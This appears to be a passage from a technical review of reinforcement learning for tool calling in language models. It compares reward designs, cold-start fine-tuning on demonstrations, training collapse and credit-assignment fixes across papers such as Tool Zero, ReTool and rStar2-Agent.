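When the reference contains a call, a response without one gets the lowest possible score. With graded rewards, the tool-initiation equation compares the average reward of rollouts with and without a call. Under this scoring, the comparison favours calling from the first step, however clumsy the calls are. GRPO can also learn from clumsy calls. If one of four rollouts makes a partly correct call and the other three make none, the call receives an advantage of +1.73, the same as a perfect call would.

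The training data contain a reference call for every step of a task, so the model can earn a reward at each step without first completing the whole chain of calls.

Qian and colleagues tested four models, and each did best when trained directly with GRPO, without first being fine-tuned on demonstrations (the "GRPO Cold Start" runs). They report a gain of 17% over the untrained models and 15% over supervised fine-tuning, which implies that fine-tuning alone added very little.

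They argue that supervised fine-tuning makes a model overfit to patterns in its demonstrations. In their example, a model fine-tuned on long reasoning writes phrases such as "but wait" without reconsidering, and fails to reject a tool that doesn't suit the request. The reward probably also reduced the need for demonstrations. A cold start helps most when successful calls are rare, but instruction-tuned models can usually write a recognisable call, which GRPO can then improve through partial credit.

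### Tool Zero: the same approach from base models

In *Tool Zero*, Zeng, Ding and colleagues (2025) used RL to train the 7B and 32B base versions of Qwen2.5, after finding that the benefits of supervised fine-tuning carried over poorly to new tasks. Their main test was the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Fine-tuning an 8B Llama model on ToolACE, a large synthetic collection of function calls, raised its score from 61.1% to 78.6% on the part of BFCL that most resembles ToolACE. Its score on conversations with several turns fell from 9.6% to 7.8%.

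Their own training begins with a lenient reward and gradually replaces it with a strict one. The lenient reward splits the response and the reference into elements, $Y$ and $Y^*$, such as function names, parameter names and values, and measures how much of the reference appears in the response:

$$r_{\text{lenient}} = -0.5 + \frac{|Y \cap Y^*|}{|Y^*|}$$

The strict reward gives 1 for a call that matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. It also adds 0.3 for using several tools together correctly and subtracts 0.3 for each wrong parameter value. At training step $t$, the strict reward has weight $\sigma = 1/(1+e^{-\kappa(t-m)})$ and the lenient reward has weight $1-\sigma$. The weights are equal at step $m$, and $\kappa$ sets how quickly weight shifts from the lenient reward to the strict one.

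The currency call has seven elements: one function name, three parameter names and three values. With one wrong value, it earns 0.36 from the lenient reward and −0.3 from the strict one. A base model can therefore learn from rough attempts early on, but must become precise after the switch to the strict reward. The switch is also needed because the lenient reward doesn't penalise extra elements, so a response that listed many functions and values could score well.

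Zeng and colleagues also replaced function and parameter names in the training data with placeholders such as "func_1", so the model had to rely on each tool's description instead of familiar names.

| Model | Training | BFCL overall | BFCL multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Instruction tuning only | 53.7% | 7.6% |
| ToolACE-8B | Supervised fine-tuning | 58.4% | 7.8% |
| Hammer2.1-7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 61.8% | 23.5% |
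| ToolRL-7B | RL from an instruction-tuned model | 58.4% | 18.1% |
| Tool-Zero-7B | RL from a base model | 65.2% | 25.9% |
| Tool-Zero-32B | RL from a base model | 67.1% | 28.2% |

Tool-Zero-7B beat both ToolACE-8B and ToolRL-7B by almost seven points, and it beat Hammer by about half that margin. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of skipping demonstrations. ToolACE-8B learned from the same dataset as Tool-Zero but started from a Llama model, and ToolRL-7B was trained with a different reward. Zeng and colleagues classify ToolRL as RL with supervised fine-tuning, although Qian and colleagues present their method as direct RL. Still, the results show that a general base model can learn function calling without demonstrations when the reward gives partial credit.

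### Chemistry: a short warm-up matches or beats RL

A controlled comparison in chemistry had a different result. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions that need two to six tool calls in sequence, 3.15 on average. For example, to find the molecular weight of (5-bromo-2-methoxyphenyl)methanol, the model must first look up the compound's database number, 612298, and then pass it to a second tool, which returns 217.06. The model can't guess the database number, so it can't write the second call until it has read the result of the first.

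The paper compares four versions of each of three models: one with no further training, one warmed up on demonstrations, one trained with RL alone, and one given the warm-up and then RL. The Qwen2.5 and Llama models were already instruction-tuned, although the paper calls them base models. The warm-up was three passes over demonstrations built from the reference calls for 1,394 questions. RL ran for 100 steps, with five rollouts per question.

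In the table, precision is the share of the model's calls that named a tool in the reference, recall is the share of reference calls that the model made, and F1 combines the two. A language model judged whether the final answers were correct.

| Model | Training | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 85.1% | 86.2% | 85.6% | 54.0% |
| | Warm-up only | 93.9% | 93.2% | 93.5% | 65.5% |
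| | RL only | 94.3% | 90.0% | 92.1% | 60.0% |
| | Both | 96.3% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 36.7% | 84.9% | 51.3% | 24.5% |
| | Warm-up only | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% | 69.5% |
| | RL only | 95.3% | 93.6% | 94.5% | 62.5% |
| | Both | 96.3% | 95.6% | 95.9% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 87.9% | 73.8% | 80.2% | 53.0% |
| | Warm-up only | 93.3% | 93.5% | 93.4% | 65.5% |
| | RL only | 93.1% | 77.3% | 84.5% | 57.0% |
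| | Both | 96.3% | 95.1% | 95.7% | 68.0% |

The warm-up alone beat RL alone on F1 and on correct answers for all three models. The size of the gap depended on what the untrained model did wrong. Llama made far too many calls, more than seven per question, and RL removed the surplus almost as well as the warm-up's demonstrations did. Qwen3-4B made too few, and RL raised its recall by only 3.5 points, compared with almost 20 for the warm-up. GRPO can discourage surplus calls because they appear in the rollouts, but it has few examples of the missing calls to reinforce.

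Dariani and colleagues offer two explanations for the warm-up's advantage. Demonstrations show the correct calls token by token, whereas RL gives one number for an entire rollout. Demonstrations also end with a complete written answer, which the RL reward doesn't score. That may be why Llama's correct answers fell from 139 to 128 out of 200 after RL followed the warm-up, even though its calls improved. The 11-question drop could also be due to chance.

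RL may teach the model to recover from errors, which these demonstrations can't do because they contain only successful calls. In one rollout, the model misspelled a parameter name, read the error message and repeated the call correctly. It may have had this skill before this training, though, since instruction-tuned models are trained on many corrected mistakes.

The chemistry experiments also show why a reward for calls must penalise extra ones. When the reward counted only recall, Qwen2.5-7B reached 98.3% recall by making 18.3 calls per question. About half of those calls repeated a tool it had already used, and 97% of rollouts used up the call budget without giving an answer. Once the reward included precision, the average returned to about three calls and every rollout finished. Tool Zero's lenient reward has the same weakness, but the reward's influence fades during training.

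The disagreement with ToolRL probably comes from differences in the tests. Dariani and colleagues built their demonstrations from the same collection as their test questions, with the same tools and format. Qian and colleagues tested their models on several benchmarks, including ones with unfamiliar tools and goals. Zeng and colleagues' results for the ToolACE model fit this explanation, because fine-tuning helped on familiar kinds of question but not on others. Chemistry questions also need several correct calls in a row, which makes chance successes rarer.

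### Valid calls disappear while the skill remains

Rewards that grade each call protect against a model that prefers to answer without tools. They are less common for long tasks, where a grader may check only whether the whole task succeeded. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on 300 multi-turn BFCL tasks. A rollout earned a reward of 1 if the final system state and the sequence of calls both passed their checks, and 0 otherwise.

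With RL alone, the reward for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct suddenly dropped to near zero. The problem lay in control tokens, the special markers that open and close a tool call or end the model's turn. Hao and colleagues sorted the model's outputs into four states:

- **Healthy tool call:** both markers are in place and the content between them is valid.
- **Healthy response:** the model writes ordinary text with no tool markers and ends its turn properly.
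- **Polluted text:** stray markers appear, such as an opening marker in the middle of a sentence or a call that never closes.
- **Collapsed:** the model writes almost nothing except markers, for example opening a call and immediately ending its turn.

Early in training, nearly all outputs were well-formed. Stray markers then became more common in ordinary text, and eventually the model produced little but empty, malformed calls. The markers had become so probable that the model generated them in place of the call's content. This differs from the usual tool-use collapse, in which the model learns to prefer answering without tools.

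The best evidence that the skill survived comes from ACEBench, another function-calling test with tools that were new to the model. Hao and colleagues ran it in the Qwen format used for training and in ACEBench's own format. The collapsed model scored 0% in the Qwen format and 24.8% in ACEBench's, compared with 26.0% for the untrained model in ACEBench's format. It could therefore still choose functions and fill in parameters when the prompt called for different markers. The surviving skill was modest, since both models scored 0% on multi-turn tasks in ACEBench's format. The result shows that RL left an existing ability intact, but doesn't show that it taught the model anything.

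Hao and colleagues attribute the spikes to a lack of supervision over structure, but they don't derive the spikes from the reward. Sparse success may have contributed. The untrained Qwen2.5 model solved only 3.5% of the test tasks. At that rate, three out of four groups of eight would contain no success, and the remaining groups would strongly influence the model. The penalty for drifting from the reference model, weighted at only 0.0001, did little to hold the marker probabilities in place. SimpleTIR attributes a related instability to unlikely tokens causing oversized updates, but Hao and colleagues didn't test whether that happened here.

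### Demonstrations before RL, and between rounds of RL

A cold start prevented the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The reward rose smoothly, and the final model solved 17.3% of the multi-turn tasks, compared with 0% after RL alone. Fine-tuning alone reached 16.8%, so almost all of the gain came from the demonstrations.

The cold start didn't protect Qwen3-1.7B in the same way. Fine-tuning raised its score from 12.5% to 20.0%, and RL at first performed much better from this start than without one. Training then collapsed, and the final checkpoint scored 0%. Hao and colleagues blame a format mismatch. Qwen3 normally reasons inside special tags, and an empty pair of tags switches this reasoning off. Their RL prompts included the empty tags, but the demonstrations didn't. A cold start can therefore leave a model fragile if the RL prompts contain even slightly different markers from those in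 the demonstrations.

Two other methods gave the model help during RL. The first added a written hint about how to solve the task to two of every eight rollouts, then updated the model as if it had seen no hint. The final scores were 0% for Qwen2.5 and 0.8% for Qwen3. The second replaced one of every eight rollouts with a correct solution, and the scores were 1.5% and 0%, respectively. Both methods train the model on text it would have been unlikely to write from that prompt, and its output probabilities shifted much faster than in standard RL. The failure of hints doesn't rule out a prompted start, because a prompt can also stay in place during the update.

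Alternating between RL and supervised fine-tuning worked better. After each round of RL, Hao and colleagues collected the tasks on which every rollout had failed and fine-tuned the model on the correct solutions. The RL rounds grew longer, from 50 steps to 150 for Qwen2.5. A second version added reflections in which GPT-5-mini analysed the model's mistakes and gave correct calls for similar situations.

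The next table gives the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Both ACEBench columns use tools that were absent from training.

| Training | BFCL multi-turn | ACEBench, familiar format | ACEBench, unfamiliar format |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 31.6% | 26.0% |
| RL only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.8% |
| Fine-tuning only | 16.8% | 24.1% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then RL | 17.3% | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Alternating with corrected failures | 20.0% | 21.6% | 8.8% |
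| Alternating with corrections and reflections | 25.8% | 25.8% | 12.0% |

Alternation gave the best results on the training benchmark, but the untrained model did better with new tools in either format. A separate fine-tuning stage did the most damage, reducing the score in the unfamiliar format to zero. This supports the argument by Qian and Zeng and their colleagues that supervised fine-tuning ties a model to the details of its demonstrations. The reflections recovered part of the loss, perhaps because they described many situations in ordinary language. They also brought in knowledge from a much stronger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of alternation.

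For Qwen3-1.7B, alternation with corrected failures reached 23.3%, slightly above the 20.0% from fine-tuning alone, and the version with reflections reached 19.5%. Alternation mainly helped by stopping RL from destroying what this model had learned from the demonstrations. Hao and colleagues used only 300 training tasks and two small models, so larger models may be less prone to this failure.

### How credit turns against calls

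*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines a slower decline, in which the model keeps calling a tool but more of its calls fail. The model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on competition mathematics with a Python interpreter. Validation accuracy rose to 39.0% by step 200 and then fell to 26.6% by step 500, below the 35% of a model trained without tools. The share of rollouts with a call rose from an average of 67.8% in the first 200 steps to 72.1% afterwards, while the share of calls that ran successfully fell from 69.4% to 48.4%.

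The paper looks for the cause in how a multi-turn version of GRPO assigns credit. Like ordinary GRPO, it penalises even a call that ran perfectly if the final answer is wrong. In this version, a rollout's reward also counts once for each of its turns when the algorithm computes the mean and standard deviation. For a group with both right and wrong answers, the total credit for tool-call tokens is

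$$\text{tool credit} = \frac{M\sigma}{N}\,(\bar m^{+} - \bar m^{-})$$

where $M$ is the number of turns, $N$ the number of tokens, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the reward across turns, and $\bar m^{+}$ and $\bar m^{-}$ the average number of tool-call tokens per turn in correct and incorrect rollouts. The total is negative whenever incorrect rollouts contain more tool-call tokens per turn.

This can happen even when most answers are right. Suppose five of eight rollouts make one call each and answer correctly, while the other three make three calls each and answer wrongly. If every call has 100 tokens and every rollout ends with one turn for the answer, correct rollouts have 50 tool-call tokens per turn and incorrect ones have 75. Correct rollouts get an advantage of +1.10 and incorrect ones get −0.91. The calls contain 500 tokens across the correct rollouts and 900 across the incorrect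 ones, so the total is $500 \times 1.10 - 900 \times 0.91$, or about −274 before dividing by $N$.

Incorrect rollouts contain more calls partly because failed calls lead to retries. At step 500, the model called the tool again on the next turn after 89.4% of failed first calls but only 11.9% of successful ones. If the final answer is wrong, training also penalises each retry, including one that fixed the call's error.

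Longer rollouts also have proportionally more influence because the training method averages over all tokens in a batch. With this averaging, tool credit was negative in 80.8% of the 500 batches. Giving each rollout equal weight would have reduced this to 8.2%.

A negative total doesn't prove that training suppresses calls, and the call rate rose slightly in this run. The effect on a token depends on how its advantage compares with those of the alternatives at the same point. Once a call has begun, a penalty shared by every continuation should largely cancel out on average, although it may not in a small sample. The formula therefore identifies a plausible source of damage but doesn't explain why the remaining calls failed more often.

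### Corrections and replay

The paper's remedy, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), has three parts. If the average advantage of the tool-call tokens in a group is negative, one part raises all of their advantages by the same amount to bring the average to zero. In the example above, the advantage of each of the 1,400 tokens would rise by about 0.20. Calls in correct rollouts still receive more credit than calls in incorrect ones.

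Another part compares the average reward of rollouts that used the tool with that of rollouts that didn't, for the same question. The difference estimates $C - D$, which drives the tool-initiation equation. TACA adds a multiple of this difference to the advantage of the marker that opens a call and subtracts the same amount from the advantage of the marker that opens a direct answer. If tools lower accuracy on a question, this correction discourages calls. The correction shrinks when either kind of rollout is rare and is zero when one is missing, so it can't restore calls that have already disappeared.

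The third part, supervised replay, saves calls from correct rollouts along with the preceding text. At each update, the model also trains on up to 32 saved examples, learning to reproduce only the tokens of the call. This resembles Hao and colleagues' alternation between RL and fine-tuning, except that the demonstrations come from the model itself. Replay can only preserve a skill the model has already shown, because the store stays empty until the model makes a call and answers correctly.

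| Model | Multi-turn GRPO | TACA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 28.6% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 39.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.6% | 46.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 13.6% | 15.2% |

These are averages over six mathematics benchmarks. Removing any one part from the 1.5B run lowered the average by about three points, to 30.2% without replay and 30.3% without the correction for negative credit. These drops are better evidence than the sign of the total that credit assignment matters, although the configuration lists only one training seed. TACA also raised the 1.5B model's success rate on WebShop, a simulated shopping task, from 56.8% to 67.2%.

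### Telling the failures apart in training logs

The number of valid calls alone doesn't show whether a model is avoiding tools or has lost the syntax. Suppose 600 of 1,000 rollouts attempt a call at the start of training, and 540 of those attempts are valid. Later, only 54 are valid. Those 54 could come from 60 attempts, in which case the model rarely calls tools but still gets the syntax right 90% of the time, or from 600 attempts, in which case it calls tools as often as before but most of the calls are broken.

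Recording attempts and valid calls separately is therefore useful. Any trace of a call, even a lone opening marker, should count as an attempt. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* reports runs that show two of the possible patterns, with successful execution as the measure of quality.

| Run | Rollouts with a call | Calls that ran successfully |
|---|---|---|
| ReTool comparison, 1.5B, steps 1–100 | 1.5% | 79.5% |
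| TACA, 1.5B, steps 1–100 | 75.8% | 86.3% |
| Multi-turn GRPO, 3B, steps 1–200 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Multi-turn GRPO, 3B, steps 201–500 | 72.1% | 48.4% |

The ReTool comparison is a clear case of avoidance, since the model almost never called the interpreter but most of its calls ran. The prompt told the model that it must use code at least once, but that didn't keep it calling the interpreter. The instruction may even have put the model at a disadvantage from the start, since the untrained 1.5B model averaged 21.0% without tools and 5.5% when prompted to use them. Accuracy during training didn't reveal the problem either. It was 49.2% for the ReTool comparison and 48.1% for TACA, but TACA finished 4.7 points ahead on the benchmarks.

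The 3B run shows the opposite pattern, with frequent calls that increasingly fail. Broken syntax may not be the cause, because failed executions also include valid calls whose code has bugs or exceeds the time limit. A third count, the share of attempts that the system can parse, whether or not they then run, separates syntax errors from these other failures. That share collapses in Hao and colleagues' control-token failure. If it holds steady while execution success falls, the model is writing well-formed calls with worse contents.

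A control-token failure can also reduce the number of attempted calls, because some collapsed outputs contain only the end-of-turn marker. If the log counts only calls, this looks like the model is avoiding tools. Empty responses and a sudden drop in reward point to a control-token failure, since a model that avoids tools still writes ordinary answers and often keeps its reward. If the logs are still unclear, researchers can test the same checkpoint with a different call format, as Hao and colleagues did with ACEBench. If valid calls return, the model can still call tools and the markers are the problem.

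## ReTool and the making of tool-use demonstrations

People rarely write down solutions in which they stop to run a program, so developers have to create the demonstrations for a cold start themselves. Some demonstrations teach little beyond the format of a call, while others also show when to make a call and how to reason with its result. In later papers in this area, researchers most often compare their methods with ReTool, which researchers at ByteDance published in April 2025.

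### Turning written solutions into solutions with code

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ReTool*, edited solutions that already existed instead of asking a model to solve problems with a tool.

1. They collected written solutions to mathematics problems from sources such as the public OpenThoughts dataset. Human experts and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 filtered out the invalid ones.
2. Using a prompt template, they had each solution rewritten so that code and its output replaced the manual calculations that a program could do better.
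3. A format check made the syntax uniform, so that the system could reliably detect calls during RL.
4. An answer check removed every rewritten solution whose final answer was wrong.
5. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the result for two passes.
6. They then trained the model with PPO and a live interpreter. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise, with nothing extra for code that ran.

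Suppose a written solution calculates the remainder when $17^5$ is divided by 23 over several lines. It finds that $17^2$ leaves 13 and $17^4$ leaves 8, so $17^5$ leaves 21. The rewritten version replaces these lines with one line of Python and the interpreter's output, 21. The reasoning before and after can stay unchanged.

The table compares the resulting model with three others, all built on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Each AIME score is an average over 32 attempts at the 30 questions.

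| Training | RL steps | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.7% | – |
| Code demonstrations only | 0 | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| Text demonstrations, then RL without a tool | 1,080 | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Code demonstrations, then RL with the interpreter | 400 | 67.0% | 49.3% |

The clearest result is that RL added 26 points on AIME24 and 15 on AIME25 after the cold start. The text-only run had its own cold start, on written solutions, so comparing it with ReTool measures the value of code across both stages. ReTool scored 27 points higher on AIME24, but the step counts exaggerate the saving in training time because steps with tool calls can take much longer. In ToRL, a step with one tool call took about twice as long as a step with none.

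Neither comparison isolates the effect of the cold start. The 14-point gain from demonstrations alone comes closer, but the demonstrations were long, careful solutions as well as examples of tool use, and imitating long reasoning can raise a score without any code. Testing whether RL needed the demonstrations would require training the original model with the interpreter and no cold start, and Feng and colleagues report no such run. The nearest substitute is SimpleTIR, which started from a base model of the same size without demonstrations and matched ReTool on AIME25 but not on AIME24. This suggests that the demonstrations helped but were not essential.

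### How code use changed during RL

Feng and colleagues tracked the model's behaviour on the AIME questions at each saved checkpoint. The share of responses containing code rose to about 98% by the end of training. The average amount of code per response grew almost fivefold, and the number of correct pieces of code on the test set rose from about 1,000 to 5,000. Responses shrank from roughly 10,000 tokens to 6,000, as short programs replaced long calculations. Code also began proportionally earlier in the response.

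Before RL, the model used code mostly to calculate and verify, and afterwards it used code for more varied purposes. It also learned to fix its own programs, although the demonstrations didn't explicitly train it to do so. In one response, it called a function it had not defined in that code block, read the error message, and rewrote the program with the definition included.

This is the opposite of tool-use collapse, and it fits the tool-initiation equation if the cold start had made solutions with code more accurate than solutions without it. Feng and colleagues don't report the two accuracies separately, so this explanation is an inference. A share near 98% doesn't show how many useful calls each response contains. Zhang, He and colleagues report that recipes such as ReTool's often suffer interaction collapse, in which a model goes from many-step tool use to one or two shallow checks.

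### The missing decision to call

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, object to demonstrations made in this way. In the example above, the text before the code was written by someone about to do the calculation by hand, so it gives no reason to use a program, such as the step being long or error-prone. A model trained on it is shown how to call the interpreter, but gets few clues about when or why to do so. Because the editing keeps only solutions that reach the right answer, the demonstrations may also contain little about what to do when a call fails.

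Yu and colleagues instead record everything a teacher model does while solving problems with a real interpreter. These end-to-end demonstrations include the analysis before a call, checks on the result, and changes of plan after an error. Hu and colleagues later varied how much reasoning comes before each call to see whether that affects how well tool use persists through RL.

To compare the two kinds of demonstrations, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned two small models separately on ReTool's and on 3,000 of their own, with identical settings. The table lists the resulting scores alongside those they report for the untrained models.

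| Model and test | Untrained, no tool | Untrained, with tool | Rewritten demonstrations | End-to-end demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME24 | 16.7% | 4.8% | 6.8% | 17.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME25 | 10.0% | 5.6% | 5.2% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, AIME24 | 63.3% | 17.9% | 4.4% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, AIME25 | 47.4% | 16.3% | 3.7% | 29.8% |

Models trained on end-to-end demonstrations score higher than those trained on rewritten ones in every comparison, by 11 to 29 points. They also solve more questions at least once, which GRPO needs. On AIME24, the Qwen3 model solved 76% of the questions at least once in 32 attempts after training on end-to-end demonstrations, and 35% after training on rewritten ones.

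The gap is suspiciously large, though. Fine-tuning on rewritten demonstrations cut the Qwen3 model's score with a tool from 17.9% to 4.4%, whereas the same method raised a 32B model's score by 14 points in Feng and colleagues' experiment. Omitting the decision to call can hardly explain such a fall, so something else probably went wrong. Possible causes include Yu and colleagues' five passes over the data and their learning rate, which was 50 times the one Feng and colleagues list. They also capped responses at 16,384 tokens, and a small model that imitates very long solutions may run out of room before it answers.

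The two datasets differ in more than how their tool calls were produced. ReTool's demonstrations cover only mathematics. Yu and colleagues drew a third of their problems from LeetCode programming problems, a third from ReTool and a third from s1-1k, a small set of difficult questions. A different model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, wrote the solutions, and a scoring model selected the best ones for the LeetCode and ReTool problems. Because their set includes new solutions to 1,000 of ReTool's problems, they could have run a fairer test by fine-tuning one model on the old solutions to those problems and another on the new ones, although the two sets of solutions would still come from different teacher models.

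The comparison also stops after fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues conclude that end-to-end demonstrations are a much stronger starting point for RL, but they don't report RL results from the rewritten ones. Their account of what rewritten data lacks is reasonable, but ReTool's results suggest that RL can supply some of it, since the timing of calls and the repair of failed code both improved during RL without demonstrations.

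### After the end-to-end cold start

From the end-to-end start, RL took the Qwen3 model to 70.9% on AIME24 and 68.1% on AIME25 within 450 steps. A more conservative version of GRPO, with a tighter clipping limit and no penalty for overlong responses, peaked at 54.7% and 40.9% from the same start. Both runs used the same demonstrations, so the gaps of about 16 and 27 points came from the design of the RL stage.

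The 7B model's average reward stayed around zero when Yu and colleagues trained it on all 30,000 RL problems, apparently because most were too hard for it. They then had the fine-tuned model attempt each problem eight times, dropped those it always or never solved, and balanced the rest by difficulty. The reward rose substantially when they trained on that selection.

Yu and colleagues also compared RL with and without cold-start fine-tuning, which ReTool did not do. They used a different kind of model, the reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which is trained to work through problems at length in words. When they applied RL to it directly, it scored well from the beginning but rarely called the interpreter, and its average number of calls gradually fell to zero. After fine-tuning on their demonstrations, the model used the interpreter actively and did much better in RL.

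This is good evidence for a cold start because the runs used the same model and RL method. The reward in these runs included 0.1 for each call, up to a cap, and the prompt included an instruction to plan first and then use the tools. Neither was enough to keep the model calling tools, probably because it already did well with text alone and made few calls for the bonus to reinforce. The reasoning model in Jin and colleagues' search experiments had a similar problem.

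Even with the cold start, the reasoning model ended up only matching the ordinary instruction-tuned model overall. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the effort the reasoning model needed to unlearn its habit of reasoning at length in words.

### Format without reasoning: rStar2-Agent

If long reasoning in words competes with tool use, a cold start could leave out that reasoning. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen3-14B-Base in *rStar2-Agent*. They wanted fine-tuning to teach the model to follow instructions and write well-formed calls. They left the reasoning to RL because they thought that heavy fine-tuning on reasoning risks overfitting and that a model that starts with short answers takes less compute to train.

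Although the stage is light in content, it uses about 222,000 examples: 165,000 function calls, 30,000 examples of following instructions and 27,000 conversations. The function calls include 48,000 programming examples that Shang and colleagues converted into the structured format the model would use to call the interpreter.

| Test | Qwen3-14B-Base | After this fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 62.0% | 57.4% |
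| AIME24 | – | 3.3% |
| AIME25 | – | 0% |
| BFCL (function calling) | – | 63.1% |

The fine-tuned model was slightly better at calling functions than Alibaba's finished version of Qwen3-14B, which scored 61.5% on BFCL, but it solved only one AIME24 question in 30 and none from AIME25. After 510 steps of RL with a Python interpreter, it reached 80.6% on AIME24 and 69.8% on AIME25. Alibaba's version, which had been trained extensively in reasoning, scored 79.3% and 70.4%.

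A cold start therefore doesn't have to show a model how to solve problems with a tool, or even raise its accuracy. A low score may have helped here. The model wrote valid calls from the start but was not yet good at solving hard problems in words, so tool-free answers competed little with tool calls. It could still solve easier problems, so RL had successes to reinforce.

The RL stage also favoured tool use through its choice of rollouts. The reward depended only on the answer, but Shang and colleagues sampled 32 rollouts per question and trained on 16 of them. Among correct rollouts, they favoured those with a smaller share of failed tool calls. They treated a correct rollout with no calls as if half its calls had failed, "to encourage tool usage", so it was less likely to be used in the update than one whose calls all worked. This acts like a small bonus for tool use, so the survival of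 tool calls can't be attributed to fine-tuning alone.

### Demonstrations from the model's own attempts

Rewriting and recording both use text the model didn't write. A model that can already make an occasional good call can write its own demonstrations through *rejection sampling*: it attempts many problems, a filter keeps the successful attempts, and the model is fine-tuned on those. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) used two rounds of this to teach a 32B code model the format of tool calls, then started RL from the resulting model. The model had already been fine-tuned, and the extra rounds were needed only for the experiments in which it called Python while reasoning. The paper is about how strict tests affect the speed of generated programs. Every tool-use run started from the same model, so the study doesn't measure how much the two rounds contributed.

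Rejection sampling discards failed tool calls, whereas in GRPO they would push the model away from calling. If a model makes a successful call in 2% of its attempts, 100,000 attempts give about 2,000 demonstrations. If the filter also discards successes without a call, every remaining example teaches tool use. The demonstrations are also in the model's own style, so fine-tuning trains it on less unfamiliar text. *R1-Searcher++* builds its cold start for search in much the same way.

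Such demonstrations, however, cover only problems the model can already solve. *Tool-to-Self* (2026), a method for vision-language models, instead starts with rollouts in which the student model went wrong. It repairs them using a tool's observations of the image, and a teacher arranges the successful repairs into demonstrations, so each one addresses a mistake the student makes. Unusually, later training teaches the model to work without the tools.

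### Which teacher and which problems

In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined these choices one at a time, using Qwen3 reasoning models with 4 and 30 billion parameters. When offered an interpreter, the smaller model averaged 0.07 calls per rollout and the larger made none. Offering the interpreter still lowered their accuracy on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, by four and eight points respectively.

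Cheng and colleagues compared two candidate teachers that were about equally accurate but worked differently. GPT-OSS-120B wrote short pieces of code, 137 tokens on average, and reused variables from earlier calls. MiniMax-M2.7 wrote self-contained programs of 325 tokens, and used the tool on only 66% of problems, compared with almost 100% for GPT-OSS. The 4B model made 29.3 calls per problem after fine-tuning on 16,000 GPT-OSS solutions, and 1.2 after fine-tuning on the same number from MiniMax. The version trained on GPT-OSS solutions was more accurate, and its responses were just over half as long. Cheng and colleagues argue that a small model can write short snippets more reliably. The difference in how often the teachers used the tool probably contributed too.

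They also selected problems on which the teacher did much better with the interpreter than without it. Training on these instead of randomly chosen problems raised the student's score on HMMT25, another competition, from 69.6% to 75.0%. Demonstrations on such problems contain calls that matter to the answer, which may help the student learn *when* to call.

Fine-tuning on tool use alone lowered the 4B model's accuracy on BeyondAIME without an interpreter from 54.3% to 34.1%, and 44% of its responses hit the length limit. The model kept writing programs, making up their output and revising them. Adding text-only solutions to the demonstrations raised accuracy without the interpreter to 49.0% and barely changed accuracy with it.

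Training only on tool-use demonstrations widened the gap between the model's scores with and without the tool to about 19 points, mostly by lowering the score without it. With the mixture, the gap was four points. By the tool-initiation equation, the model with the wider gap should be less likely to stop calling the tool, an implication that Cheng and colleagues don't discuss. A high call rate after a cold start therefore doesn't always mean the model has learned to use the tool well. The calculation is rough because the two scores come from different prompts.

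### How long to fine-tune

Cheng and colleagues followed the 30B model through 16 passes over the demonstrations, and describe three phases.

- **Form:** tool calls rise sharply, but accuracy drops and more responses run out of space. Many calls repeat an earlier check or explore aimlessly.
- **Substance:** the number of calls levels off and their results begin to help. Accuracy improves, both on single attempts and on the chance that at least one of eight attempts is right.
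- **Noise:** the model picks up quirks of the teacher, such as the length of its responses. Accuracy stalls or declines.

They then started RL from three checkpoints, one from each phase, taken after one, eight and 16 passes. Only the run that started from the eight-pass checkpoint remained stable.

After one pass, the model called the tool often and badly. Cheng and colleagues say that RL with an outcome-only reward amplified these faulty patterns until training collapsed. The tool-initiation equation would predict a milder result, with the model making fewer of the calls that lower accuracy. But the equation leaves out the instability of long rollouts, which SimpleTIR traced to unlikely tokens building up from turn to turn.

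The failure after 16 passes is harder to foresee, because that model was more accurate on single attempts than the one after eight. RL systems generally use one program to generate rollouts quickly and another to compute the updates, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Cheng and colleagues found that this mismatch was about five times as large after 16 passes as after eight. They suggest that a model which has partly overfitted to its teacher is more likely to produce very improbable tokens after reading a tool's output, and these make the updates unreliable.

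Accuracy after fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to when to stop, which also weakens conclusions drawn from this accuracy alone, including Yu and colleagues' comparison of demonstrations. Cheng and colleagues instead track rollout length and the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. The chance of success indicates how many questions will give RL a successful attempt to reinforce, and rollout length can reveal that the model is copying the length of the teacher's responses.

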